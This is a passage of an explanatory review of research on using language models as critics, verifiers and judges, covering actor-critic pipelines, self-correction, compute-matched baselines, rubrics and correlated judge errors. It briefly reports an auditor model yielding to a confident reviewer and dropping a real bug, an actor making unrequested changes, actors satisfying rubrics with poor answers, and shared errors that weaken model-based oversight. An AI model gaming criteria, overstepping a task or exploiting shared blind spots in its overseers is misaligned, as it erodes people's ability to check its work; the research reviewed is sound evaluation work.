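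They did not match computing cost either. Self-Refine and the single reviewer each take three model calls, while MARS takes up to eleven. In Adversarial Review, the reviewer and auditor can make ten calls before the actor edits the code, and they then start again on the edited code. Adversarial Review therefore has fewer roles than MARS but does not necessarily take fewer calls. Qiu and Gill acknowledge that Adversarial Review uses more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) than zero-shot on all their benchmarks, but they did not test what the actor could do alone with that many tokens.

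Adversarial Review differs from the single-reviewer method in two ways. It adds the auditor, and it repeats the review after each edit until the reviewer finds no flaw and the auditor agrees immediately. The single-reviewer method stops after one edit. A single reviewer that also repeated its review after each edit might have gained some of the ten tasks too.

Qiu and Gill attribute the failure of Self-Refine to the critic and the actor being "the same model making the same mistakes". That cannot be the whole explanation, because Adversarial Review did better even though their reviewer and auditor are also the same model. If the gain is real, a model can find some of its own errors when the procedure has it check repeatedly or from a different angle. Moving the criticism into a separate call made no difference by itself.

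### False consensus in code review

Adversarial Review did worse when the final output was the review itself. SWE-PRBench consists of 100 real pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. A model reviews each change, and a judge, GPT-5.2, matches the model's comments to human reviewers' comments. The score, F1, combines the share of the model's comments that match a human comment with the share of human comments that the model found. A perfect match scores 1. Adversarial Review scored 0.457, below the single reviewer (0.495), MARS (0.501) and two reviewers (0.503).

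Qiu and Gill describe two cases. In one, the reviewer reported a real bug along with two or three tentative concerns. The auditor agreed with all of them and added a speculative bug of its own, and the judge marked three of the five resulting comments as fabricated. In the other, the reviewer approved the change and the auditor raised a genuine bug. The reviewer replied confidently but cited no code, the auditor conceded, and the final review omitted the bug. MARS, whose reviewers do not communicate with each other, detected the bug.

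Qiu and Gill call this false consensus, meaning agreement that comes from models yielding to each other and not from evidence. The stopping rule encourages it because Adversarial Review has no arbiter, so an exchange can end only when one side accepts the other's view or the cap on rounds is reached. Readers of the result may then believe that two models confirmed the review independently.

To fix this, they changed the prompts so that the auditor must agree, disagree by citing code that contradicts a flag, or raise a concern that it cannot yet support. If it raises an unsupported concern, the reviewer must cite code that confirms or refutes the bug. The new prompt also tells the reviewer not to drop legitimate findings just because agreement is near. F1 rose to 0.533, the highest of the five scores.

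This score probably overstates the improvement. Qiu and Gill found the failures in these 100 pull requests, rewrote the prompts to prevent them and scored the new version on the same 100. They mention no separate test set, and they did not revise the rival methods' prompts. The lead over two reviewers is only 0.030. The rewrite also changed several instructions at once, so the experiment does not show how much the demand for citations contributed. The case studies are still useful because they document one way a critic can find a real fault and then lose it in discussion.

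### Repairs to real software

The third test, SWE-bench Verified, asks a model to fix 500 reported problems in open-source Python projects. Adversarial Review fixed 376 (75.2 per cent), MARS 363 (72.6 per cent) and zero-shot 358 (71.6 per cent). Adversarial Review fixed 18 more problems than zero-shot but used about 4.5 times as many tokens. If the two sets of results were independent samples, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in five. A paired comparison could be more decisive because both methods attempted the same problems, but Qiu and Gill report only the totals.

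This test used the original prompts, so it does not check the remedy for false consensus. It also gave Adversarial Review an extra stage, in which the actor had to write a plan stating the cause of the problem and the alternatives it had considered. The plan went through review before the actor edited any code. Neither zero-shot nor MARS required a written plan, so planning alone might account for some of the 18 fixes.

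Two cases show how the review could help or harm. In Matplotlib, a plotting library, clearing a chart also erased the settings that hid some of its labels. Zero-shot and MARS both wrote patches that restored the settings afterwards, and these failed the hidden tests. The reviewer in Adversarial Review made the same mistake at first, but the auditor caught it, and the actor removed the step that erased the settings. In Astropy, an astronomy library, the task was to add one option. Zero-shot did that in 24 lines and passed. In Adversarial Review, the reviewer raised the case of a user calling a related function separately, and the auditor did not reject this as outside the task. The actor then made unrequested changes and its patch failed, which in the earlier arithmetic is an invalid flag that spoils a right answer.

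### Whether a model corrects other people's errors more readily

A separate critic might help because a model treats its own text differently from text it receives. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tested this by planting the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, which the model then continued. Everything else was the same, so a model that corrected the error only in the user's message had the knowledge to correct it in its own reply.

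Tsui measures the difference as

blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's own reply) / (share corrected in the user's message)

A model that corrects 60 of 100 errors when they come from the user, but only 21 when they appear in its own reply, has a blind spot of 1 − 21/60, or 65 per cent. The average for 14 openly available models without reasoning training was 64.5 per cent. The planted errors ranged from trivial ones, such as an answer that was off by one, to real mistakes that models had made in mathematics. This blind spot is narrower than one shared by an actor and a critic, because it covers only errors that the model can correct when they come from somebody else.

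Tsui did not ask the models to check their replies, as a self-critique prompt would, so the finding may overstate the advantage of a separate critic, which receives the actor's answer as part of a message. The models simply continued writing after the error. Adding the single word "Wait" at that point reduced the blind spot by 89.3 per cent, so a prompt to look again may provide most of the benefit of a separate critic.

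Tsui traces the effect to training data. Common collections of example answers contain almost no passages where a writer notices and corrects a mistake, while collections of reasoning traces contain many. Training one small model on 5,306 such traces cut its blind spot by 76 per cent, and models with full reasoning training had a small or negative blind spot. This may help explain why one separate reviewer did no better than Self-Refine in Qiu and Gill's test. In that test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran with reasoning on, and the Self-Refine prompt already placed the code in a user message, although it added the words "You wrote this code".

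Planted errors also exaggerate the practical benefit. Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the models as if they came from outside. The models then corrected only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them. In the earlier example of an actor with 200 wrong answers, that would repair 9 to 22 answers, while following every flag without an arbiter spoiled 24 right ones. Tsui treats the percentages as a lower bound on the share of errors that the models had the knowledge to catch.

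A fresh conversation has a similar purpose. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) proposes having a model review its work in a new session that contains the finished text but none of the conversation that produced it, on the theory that the earlier instructions and reasoning bias the model towards defending its work. Song tested this on 30 texts and programs with 150 known errors and found that the new session did better. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reanalysed the data without one run of uncertain origin. F1 was 28.6 per cent in a fresh session and 27.1 per cent in the original one, a difference that chance could easily explain (p = 0.26). A fresh session also hides the original request from the reviewer, which could cancel some of the benefit.

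### Critics from the same family and from other families

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) report in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that changing the model makes more difference than changing the conversation. They tested 37 models from seven families (sets of related models, such as Llama3 in several sizes). One model solved problems from nine collections, including mathematics, Sudoku and factual questions, and another, the verifier, judged each solution correct or incorrect.

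To measure how much the verifier helps, they imagine that the solver keeps trying until the verifier accepts an answer. With enough attempts, the share of right answers approaches the verifier's precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are right. Therefore

verifier gain = precision − solver's accuracy

Suppose a solver is right 60 per cent of the time, and a verifier rejects 60 per cent of its wrong answers and 10 per cent of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, the verifier accepts 54 of the 60 right ones and 16 of the 40 wrong ones. Precision is therefore 54/70, or 77 per cent, a gain of 17 points over the solver's own accuracy. If the verifier is prone to the same mistakes as the solver and catches only 20 per cent of the errors, it accepts 32 wrong answers, and precision drops to 63 per cent, a gain of only 3 points. Lu and colleagues tested this measure by letting solvers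 retry up to ten times in 144 solver-verifier pairings, and found that it predicted the improvements well.

Gains were smallest when a model verified its own solutions, somewhat larger when the verifier and solver were different models from the same family, and largest when they came from different families. More accurate solvers were no better than less accurate ones at improving their own work. They were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or from models in their own family, and slightly less likely to accept wrong solutions from other families. Among pairs from different families, the gain fell as the two models' solutions became more alike. This fits the Littlewood and Miller model, in which a critic helps most when the items that are hard for it differ from those that are hard for the solver.

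In the two Qwen families, reasoning training widened the difference by reducing the gain from self-verification and increasing the gain from cross-family verification. Lu and colleagues suspect that reasoning-trained models already check their own work while solving. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 per cent of Qwen3's solutions and 73 per cent of DeepSeek's, but in 1 to 2 per cent of those from the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5.

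Verification helped more with mathematics and logic puzzles than with factual questions. A completed Sudoku is much easier to check than to solve, but a verifier that lacks the relevant fact is not much better able to catch an error than the solver that made it.

These results do not show that any model from another family makes a good critic. When a strong verifier checks solvers from other families, those solvers are often weaker, so some of the gain may come from the verifier being the better model. The verifiers also only accepted or rejected answers, so the experiment did not test the feedback an actor would need to revise its draft.

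### Giving the single actor the same budget

Nearly all of these comparisons give the critic's side more compute. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) explains why this is unfair to the actor. Self-Refine with three rounds takes seven model calls, so it should be compared with sampling seven independent answers and choosing the most common one, a method known as self-consistency. The paper reports that Self-Refine and a related method, Reflexion, perform worse than repeated sampling with the same number of tokens in models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

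An example in *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) shows how the choice of baseline can reverse a conclusion, using results from Choi and colleagues (2025) averaged over 14 combinations of model and test. A debate between five copies of a model was right 71.5 per cent of the time, 4.5 points more than a single answer (67.0 per cent) but 3.2 points less than a majority vote over the copies' five answers from before the debate (74.7 per cent). The vote also needed less computation, because it used only the debate's first step.

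Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also reviewed nine published studies of systems in which models communicate. Such a system had beaten a single answer in 123 comparisons, but 53 of those wins disappeared against a baseline that sampled several answers. PACE proposes counting a gain as evidence for communication only if the baseline used at least as much of the resource in question. By that rule, Adversarial Review's lead over zero-shot is not yet evidence that its auditor helps. Voting is difficult when the answers are programs, because two correct programs rarely match word for word. For such tasks, PACE recommends a baseline that generates several independent drafts, then makes one more call to read them all and pick one or merge them.

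The most useful controlled experiment for judging a critic is that of Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*. The questions require a model to combine several facts, and every system had the same limit on thinking tokens, the text a model writes while reasoning. One of the systems comes close to an actor-critic-arbiter pipeline. Two debaters answer separately and criticise each other, and an aggregator then settles the final answer. With 500 thinking tokens in total, accuracy was:

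| Model | Question set | Single model | Debate with aggregator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | FRAMES | 24.0% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3-30B | MuSiQue | 25.0% | 22.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | FRAMES | 42.7% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70B | MuSiQue | 38.3% | 32.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | FRAMES | 48.7% | 47.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | MuSiQue | 34.0% | 32.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | FRAMES | 60.0% | 66.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | MuSiQue | 39.1% | 43.5% |

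The single model did better in six of the eight rows. Debate did better in both rows for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the budgets there were not equal in practice. Tran and Kiela found that a single Gemini call stops thinking well short of its limit, so a system that makes several calls does more visible thinking under the same nominal budget. The single model was best or statistically tied for best at every budget they tried except 100 tokens, which was too few for any system to reason properly. The limit did not count prompts or final answers, which favours debate because the debaters' prompts include each other's text.

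Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical reason. Let C be everything the single model can see, Y the right answer and M the messages that the models pass on. Since the models produce M from C, M cannot contain more information about Y than C does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The inequality implies that a critic that sees only the question and the draft adds no evidence. Such a critic can still help, because the inequality compares ideal readers and real models do not extract everything from what they read. Tran and Kiela accept that a well-structured group may do better when the context is long or noisy.

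Some of these failures come from discussion without assigned roles. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) compared debates among ten copies of a small model with copies that revised their answers alone. Debate used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens and was no more accurate. Debating copies adopted the majority's answer in up to 85.5 per cent of cases, much as Qiu and Gill's auditor yielded to the reviewer. The debaters had no criteria to apply and no arbiter, so the result may not hold for a structured pipeline.

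*When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems, comparing voting with a trained verifier that checked each solution 32 times. The verifier needed eight times as much computing to match voting, and 128 times as much to beat voting's best result by 3.8 per cent. Extra votes eventually stop helping, so a verifier is more useful when the computing budget is very large.

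A few results favour criticism when token budgets are similar. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) reports that having a model refine its answer step by step, with a weighted vote over the steps, beats parallel sampling. This supports self-critique more than separate critics. The paper gave each method the same maximum output, but the methods may have used different numbers of tokens. *Selective Critique for Cost-Aware LLM Agents in Long-Horizon Decision Making* (2026) tests an agent that calls a critic only at some steps of a long task, such as shopping on a simulated website. This agent succeeded more often than an actor with the same further training but no critic, and used a similar number of tokens or fewer.

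Clinical prediction is the clearest exception to the rule that sampling is enough. In *One Panel Does Not Fit All* (2026), self-consistency used about 19,000 tokens, compared with 1,900 for a single answer from Llama-3.1-70B, and barely improved on it. Systems that gave copies of the model different roles, such as a devil's advocate, improved clearly with a similar number of tokens, as expected where single-model bias causes most of the errors. The best system had three specialists and called an arbiter only for contested diagnoses. It scored an F1 of 87.50 with about 15,500 tokens per patient note, compared with 85.84 for a plain majority vote that used about 6,300.

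## Experiments on the critic's criteria and the evidence it sees

Qiu and Gill's experiment did not isolate the effect of making the auditor cite code. Most structured criticism combines three features, so their separate effects are hard to see. The critic is given criteria that name the faults to look for, it reports every flag in the same fields, such as location and severity, and it must quote the passage or line of code behind each flag. Even with all three, a critic may lack the document it needs to check the answer.

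### With and without the source document

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, measured how much that document matters. They gave a model the same items and instructions twice, once with the material the answer had to respect and once without it. They call the model a judge, but it looks for errors as a critic does. In one case, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and answered that they did not settle the question. The answer was fluent and suitably cautious, and its error could not be detected without the passages. A critic that saw only the answer found nothing wrong in three runs. When given the passages as well, it flagged the answer because one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

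The main comparison used 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a collection in which people have labelled whether a source document supports each claim. The critic had to decide the same thing. Kumar and colleagues scored it by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of wrong items that the critic flags and the share of right items that it leaves alone:

balanced accuracy = (catch rate + 1 − false alarm rate) / 2

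A critic that flags everything catches every error but raises a false alarm on every correct item, so it scores 0.5, the same as a critic that guesses at random.

The three models tested scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Claude Opus 4.8, which costs 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash, had the best score without the document, but that score was still about 0.19 below the worst score with it.

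Giving Gemini the document cut its false alarm rate from 43 to 15 per cent. Its balanced accuracy rose from 0.575 to 0.795, which implies that its catch rate rose from about 58 to 74 per cent. In the earlier example, where an actor gets 800 of 1,000 answers right and follows every flag, these rates would leave 755 answers right without the document and 838 with it. These totals are only an illustration, because the rates come from single claims and not whole answers, but they suggest that a critic without the source can easily do more harm than good.

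Showing the critic the source text did not help on every task. The gains of 2.5 points on dialogues and 1 point on summaries of long documents were within the range of chance. On translations from English, the share of marked errors that the critic found fell by 7 points for German and 11 points for Russian when it could see the English original. Kumar and colleagues had predicted gains on translation. They suspect that the original drew the critic's attention to the meaning and away from other faults.

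A critic can raise more false alarms with the wrong source than with no source. Kumar and colleagues counted every objection raised in any of three runs and found 12.4 false alarms per error-free answer with no source, 20.9 with another item's source, and 7.5 with the correct one. A correct reference answer had mixed effects. On news summaries, balanced accuracy was 0.565 with the summary alone, 0.769 with the article, and 0.618 with the article plus a good summary written by a person. The human summary probably lowered accuracy because two faithful summaries can select different facts, so the critic treats a true sentence as unsupported if the reference omits it. On questions with one right answer, the reference worked better than the source text (0.919 against 0.852).

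### Criteria, citations and format tested separately

Kumar and colleagues also tested several features together on 166 answers that models had written from retrieved passages. They varied whether the critic saw the passages and whether it received a list of typed requirements that defined what counted as an error. They measured each feature's effect by averaging the change it made over every possible order of adding the features. Seeing the passages raised the catch rate by 32 points. The requirements removed about 3.6 false alarms per error-free answer but did not help the critic find more errors.

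That division of labour is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Only 33 of the answers were free of errors, and Kumar and colleagues chose this analysis after their planned one had failed. The planned analysis included a fourth feature, which was replacing the language model with a small model that only checks whether one text follows from another. They had predicted that this would barely change the catch rate, but it changed it more than the passages did.

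Requiring the critic to cite evidence had a modest benefit and took little extra work. When the experimenters numbered the source sentences and required a citation for every flag, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while the catch rate slipped from 92.7 to 92.2 per cent. They had predicted that false alarms would fall by at least a quarter, but the drop was about a seventh.

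To test the output format, they let an actor revise its answers after reading the critic's report. The task was IFEval, where answers must obey constraints, such as a word limit, that a program can verify. This is how the share of satisfied constraints changed on 300 answers:

| What the actor received | Change (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| A score from 1 to 5 | +3.6 |
| The critic's objections in free text | +5.9 |
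| The critic's list of failed constraints | +1.3 |
| The checking program's list of failed constraints | +7.4 |
| Only an instruction to revise | +5.9 |

The critic's most structured report, a list, helped least because so much of it was wrong. It reported 60 per cent of the satisfied constraints as failed, compared with 52 per cent in the critic's free-text report. The program's list had a similar format and helped most. A structured format cannot make up for invalid flags, and may even make them easier for the actor to follow.

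The last row is the baseline that most studies of criticism leave out. In the full set of 1,080 answers, actors told only to revise fixed 98 constraints and broke 56. With reports from a critic that saw only the answer, they fixed 90 and broke 331, and the share of satisfied constraints fell from 84 to 70 per cent. Few real critics would be given so little information about the task, but the share still fell by 8 percentage points in a later run where the critic saw the user's request with only the constraints removed, as if they were in a separate system prompt.

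A critic with the right evidence could help, depending on the model. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the critic, given the full instruction, IFEval scores rose by 7.1 points, barely more than from just telling the actor to revise. The critic's advantage over that baseline was much larger on arithmetic problems, where it raised the share of correct solutions by 5.7 points. Just telling the actor to revise lowered that share by 19 points, because the actor abandoned correct solutions. Gemini, as the critic on the same problems, lowered it by 2 points.

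Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 testable predictions before the relevant runs. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met the standard they had set and 50 went in the predicted direction. They expected a critic without the source to do worse when they also removed the question, but its balanced accuracy rose from 0.645 to 0.790, perhaps because the question had led it to compare the answer with its own mistaken belief. They also predicted that asking the critic to restate the source before judging a summary would produce a gain of at least 5 points, but it produced a loss of 3.5. Their prediction about LLM-AggreFact, which is scored against human labels, held. The researchers, who work for the company Hosho, kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders cannot yet confirm when they made them.

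### Fixed criteria and criteria written for each question

A designer can write one list of criteria for all tasks or have a model write a new list for each task. *Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used the second approach in MultiCritique, a system that produced training data for critics. GPT-4 wrote criteria for each question, and four models then criticised each answer. They flagged each fault with its location, a description, a suggested revision, the criterion it fell under and its severity. GPT-4 sorted the flags by quality and merged the good ones into a single critique, much as an arbiter would.

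The four critics worked independently because a preliminary study had shown that models' critiques were easily swayed by those of other models, the same weakness that led to the false consensus in Qiu and Gill's code reviews. Lan and colleagues also trained a critic without the criteria. GPT-4 scored its critiques lower, at 5.46 instead of 5.71 on a ten-point scale, but scored the revisions based on them higher, at 6.17 instead of 5.78. Lan and colleagues could not explain why the revisions improved, but the result suggests that a better critique does not always produce a better answer.

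Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *CriticGen*, went further and wrote criteria for each answer as well as each question. They trained two models. The first reads a question and an answer, then lists about eight criteria and describes what scores from 0 to 5 would mean for each in this case. The second takes one criterion at a time and writes a score, a reason for the score, a suggestion specific enough to carry out (such as inserting a missing step before the conclusion) and a new version of the answer, so the critic also does the actor's revising. GPT-5 wrote the training examples for both models. For the second model, Du and colleagues kept only examples on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same score as GPT-5.

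People rated CriticGen's criteria and a fixed list of nine criteria for 240 answers, without knowing which was which. On a five-point scale, CriticGen's criteria scored higher for relevance (3.97 against 3.33) and slightly higher for coverage of the important faults (4.24 against 4.03). Du and colleagues did not compare answers revised under the two lists, so their experiment does not show that tailored criteria lead to better answers.

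Their ablations, which remove one part of a system at a time, concern what comes after the criteria. Each version received the same criteria but learned to write different things before the new answer:

| Written before the new answer | New answers rated better than the old |
|---|---|
| Score, reason and suggestion | 73.5% |
| Score and suggestion | 60.5% |
| Score and reason | 61.6% |
| Nothing | 62.4% |

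The reason and the suggestion helped only when used together. If a diagnosis and a plan are each useful, either one alone should have helped. Du and colleagues give one result per version, so differences between training runs may explain part of the pattern. The full version also writes more text before rewriting, which may itself help.

CriticGen's overall results are less impressive when compared with those of models that had no special training but received the same criteria. Its 7-billion-parameter version improved 73.2 per cent of answers and made 6.7 per cent worse. Ministral-3-14B, a model twice the size, improved 73.8 per cent, and the larger Qwen2.5-32B made only 4.3 per cent worse. GPT-5 judged all the rewrites, which may favour a model trained on GPT-5's examples. It also scored each rewrite only on the criterion that had prompted it, so a rewrite that corrected a calculation but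 garbled the explanation could count as an improvement.

*ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that fixed criteria become outdated as the actor improves. Its actor answers questions by searching for several facts in turn. At first, a useful criterion might be whether the actor searched at all. Once it has learned to search, it always meets that criterion, and its remaining mistakes are different, such as looking up the wrong person or answering too early. ARCO therefore trains a second model alongside the actor to write three new criteria for every step and score the step against them. The scores serve as rewards in the actor's training.

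The results only partly support this argument. On one set of 500 questions, a Qwen actor trained with ARCO got 42.8 per cent right, compared with 38.0 per cent when the criteria were the same for every step. It got 39.8 per cent with no written criteria, so using fixed criteria was worse than using none. But a Llama actor on the same questions lost only 1.4 points with fixed criteria, which is seven questions. ARCO's criteria also differ from the fixed ones in two ways, and only one of these, that they keep changing during training, is relevant to whether criteria go stale. The other is that they are specific to each step.

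Two older methods in the same experiments showed the opposite pattern. RaR, which fixes a list of criteria for each question before training, beat CARMO, which writes criteria during scoring, in five of six comparisons. Search-R1, which rewards only a correct final answer, beat both in five of six. ARCO did best with three criteria per step, and when it wrote nine, they covered only about three distinct themes.

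In most pipelines the actor learns nothing between rounds, but it can still repair every fault on the critic's fixed list. A critic that looks only for those faults will then pass the answer, even if the answer has other faults.

Having a model write the list of criteria can make judgments less accurate. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a result by Shen and colleagues (2026) in which carelessly generated criteria cut GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of model judges, from 55.6 to 42.9 per cent. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) suggests that models can think of enough good criteria but are bad at choosing which ones to use. If so, a person could help by pruning a model's list, which is quicker than writing one.

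### What a list of criteria costs

A critic that works from a list of criteria may miss faults the list doesn't cover. *Catching One in Five* (2026) measured this in a system that handles customer transactions in multi-turn conversations. Of 30 confirmed failure patterns, 15 were in areas the judge's rubric had no category for, such as keeping track of an order or recovering from an error. The judge flagged some of these failures but filed them under "brand voice", its loosest category. In one group of cases, the system mishandled a customer's explicit confirmation. If an actor were told this was a brand voice problem, it would probably polish the wording without fixing the order.

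Adding criteria only partly solves the problem. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) planted errors in medical answers and found that established rubrics missed clinically important ones, especially those that nobody could have anticipated when writing the rubrics. New criteria aimed at the planted errors caught some of them but also flagged the original answers. Some of those flags may have been valid, since the original answers could also contain errors, but others were probably false alarms.

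Critics also misapply the criteria they have. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) describes judges that overlooked a stated requirement or invented one. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, failed an answer that described the right search filters because it had not called them a necessary precaution, though the rubric did not require this. *RubricEval* (2026) found that judges struggled particularly with criteria about the structure of a text. GPT-4o was right only 61 per cent of the time about whether items were in the required order. Ordinary code can check many such requirements more reliably. Judges may also respond to the wording of a criterion independently of the answer, as *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that rubric text alone helps predict their verdicts.

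The other problem is that an actor that can see the list can write a poor answer that meets every criterion. *Rubricon* (2026) deliberately produces such answers to improve rubrics. One model writes a weak answer that satisfies the current list, a reviewer who has not seen the list notes the answer's faults, and another model turns the valid criticisms into new criteria. This is a sensible way to find gaps, but it does not measure how often an actor exploits them without being told to. Hiding the list from the actor would help only for a while, since every flag that names a criterion reveals part of it.

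## Measurements of how often models make the same errors

Good criteria do not help when the critic misjudges a fault the same way the actor does. Several research groups have tried to measure how often this happens by giving many models the same questions and comparing their mistakes.

### Why raw agreement misleads

The share of questions on which two models agree mostly reflects how accurate they are. If their errors are unrelated, two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right on 81 per cent of questions, while two that are each right half the time will both be right on only 25 per cent. A designer who chose critics for how often they disagree with the actor would therefore mostly choose inaccurate ones.

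One way to measure shared errors is to take only the questions that both models get wrong and count how often they give the same wrong answer. On questions with four options, two models that picked at random among the three wrong ones would match a third of the time. The match rate does not measure how often both models are wrong on the same question. Two models that were both wrong on only one question in a thousand would score 100 per cent if they gave the same wrong answer to it.

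The phi correlation measures joint failure and ignores which wrong answer each model gave. If the models' error rates are e₁ and e₂, and both are wrong on a share j of the questions, then

φ = (j − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂))

φ is the correlation ρ in the formula for the effective number of judges. Both measures matter for a critic that works out its own answer and compares it with the draft, because such a critic misses an error only when it makes the same mistake.

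Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combine the two ideas in a measure called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

CAPA counts two different wrong answers as disagreement. Chance agreement is the rate at which two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If two models are each right on 90 per cent of four-option questions and agree on 90 per cent, chance agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/3 = 0.813 and κ is 0.46. Two models that are each right on 60 per cent and agree on only 70 per cent have a κ of 0.49, so they count as slightly more alike despite agreeing less often. When a model's probabilities for each option are available, CAPA uses them instead of its top choice, so a model split 51 to 49 between two options counts as close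 to one split 49 to 51.

### Hundreds of models on the same questions

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. They used two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. Hugging Face's leaderboard had answers from 349 models to 12,032 questions, and Stanford's Helm had answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions. On Helm, the models gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

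Random choice is a low bar, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and would attract even unrelated solvers. The comparison between kinds of pairs is more informative. Kim and colleagues used a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. These are the increases in agreement when both err, in percentage points:

| Feature of the pair | Hugging Face | Helm |
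|---|---|---|
| Same company | 6.6 | 2.2 |
| Same base architecture | 7.6 | No data |
| Both one standard deviation above average accuracy | 5.0 | 13.5 |

On HELM, being accurate made two models' errors far more alike than coming from the same company did. Faulty answer keys may explain part of this. If the key marks a wrong answer as correct, two models that both solve the question count as sharing an error. Such questions make up a larger share of good models' errors because good models make fewer errors overall.

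Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, and question difficulty explained little of this.

Shared errors also distort the scores that one model gives another. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key, this grader overrated most models less accurate than itself because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong wherever its own answer was wrong.

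Goel and colleagues had nine language models judge, without an answer key, whether free-text answers from 39 models were right. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 per cent of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in its own family, and 67 per cent of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51 per cent against 41 per cent). Every judge gave the models most similar to it higher scores than their accuracy explained. After adjusting for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, and it was generally weaker for larger judges. The study does not prove that similarity causes the higher scores, because that would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

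### Two panels of judges

Kohli's nine judges came from seven model families and included GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but they were equivalent to only 2.18 independent judges. They read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as correct if it matched the majority verdict of 100 human annotators. The average judge was wrong on 32 per cent of items, and the average correlation between two judges' errors (φ) was 0.391. At these values, when one judge is wrong, another is also wrong about 59 per cent of the time.

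All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item. On 29 of the 51, they all gave the same wrong answer. They were unanimous and right on 290 items, so a pipeline that accepted every unanimous verdict would have accepted a wrong answer about one time in eleven.

About half of the confusions on the 51 items came from judges seeing a contradiction where people did not. The judges may have differed from people in how strictly they read a sentence, rather than failed to understand it. Voting gave almost no benefit. The majority was right on 72.0 per cent of items and the best single judge on 71.8 per cent. On two other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

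Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found a lower average correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. The extra judge explains almost none of the difference from Kohli's panel, since nine judges with that correlation would still be worth 3.4. The ten judges also did a different task, choosing the better of two responses from RewardBench. But Kohli's panel was worth only 2.0 independent judges on a similar task from an earlier version of that benchmark.

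The panel's low correlation is more likely to come from the models used. Hossain and colleagues' ten judges were five small open models, each with two different prompts, and they were right about 63 per cent of the time on a task where chance is 50 per cent. Random guessing can make judges' errors look independent. Suppose two judges always answer the same 26 per cent of items correctly and guess independently at random on the rest. Each will be right 63 per cent of the time, and their errors will have a φ of 0.21. The panel's low correlation may therefore reflect guessing, and need not mean that the models differ in what they can detect.

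Hossain and colleagues' test of the most capable models available supports this explanation. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different vendors, were right on 91 to 93 per cent of 400 RewardBench items. Their average correlation was 0.56, compared with 0.20 for the five small models on the same items with one prompt each. The three judges were equivalent to 1.4 independent ones.

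Faulty labels could inflate that correlation. Suppose 4 per cent of the labels are wrong, and two judges disagree with all of those labels but otherwise err independently. If each judge appears wrong on 8 per cent of items, φ will be 0.48 even though their real errors are uncorrelated. Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10 per cent of the labels at random and found that the ten-judge correlation barely changed. This result is less reassuring for the frontier judges, which make so few apparent errors that a handful of bad labels can account for half of them. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the three frontier judges were right only 71 per cent of the time and had a correlation of 0.60. Label mistakes are unlikely to explain all of that, although people may reasonably disagree about which response is safer.

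### Judges of a different design

A designer might try to avoid shared errors by using a different kind of program. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compares each of two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. All the judges applied the same criteria to texts that people had already rated, such as essays and chatbot replies, and each made 5,003 judgments.

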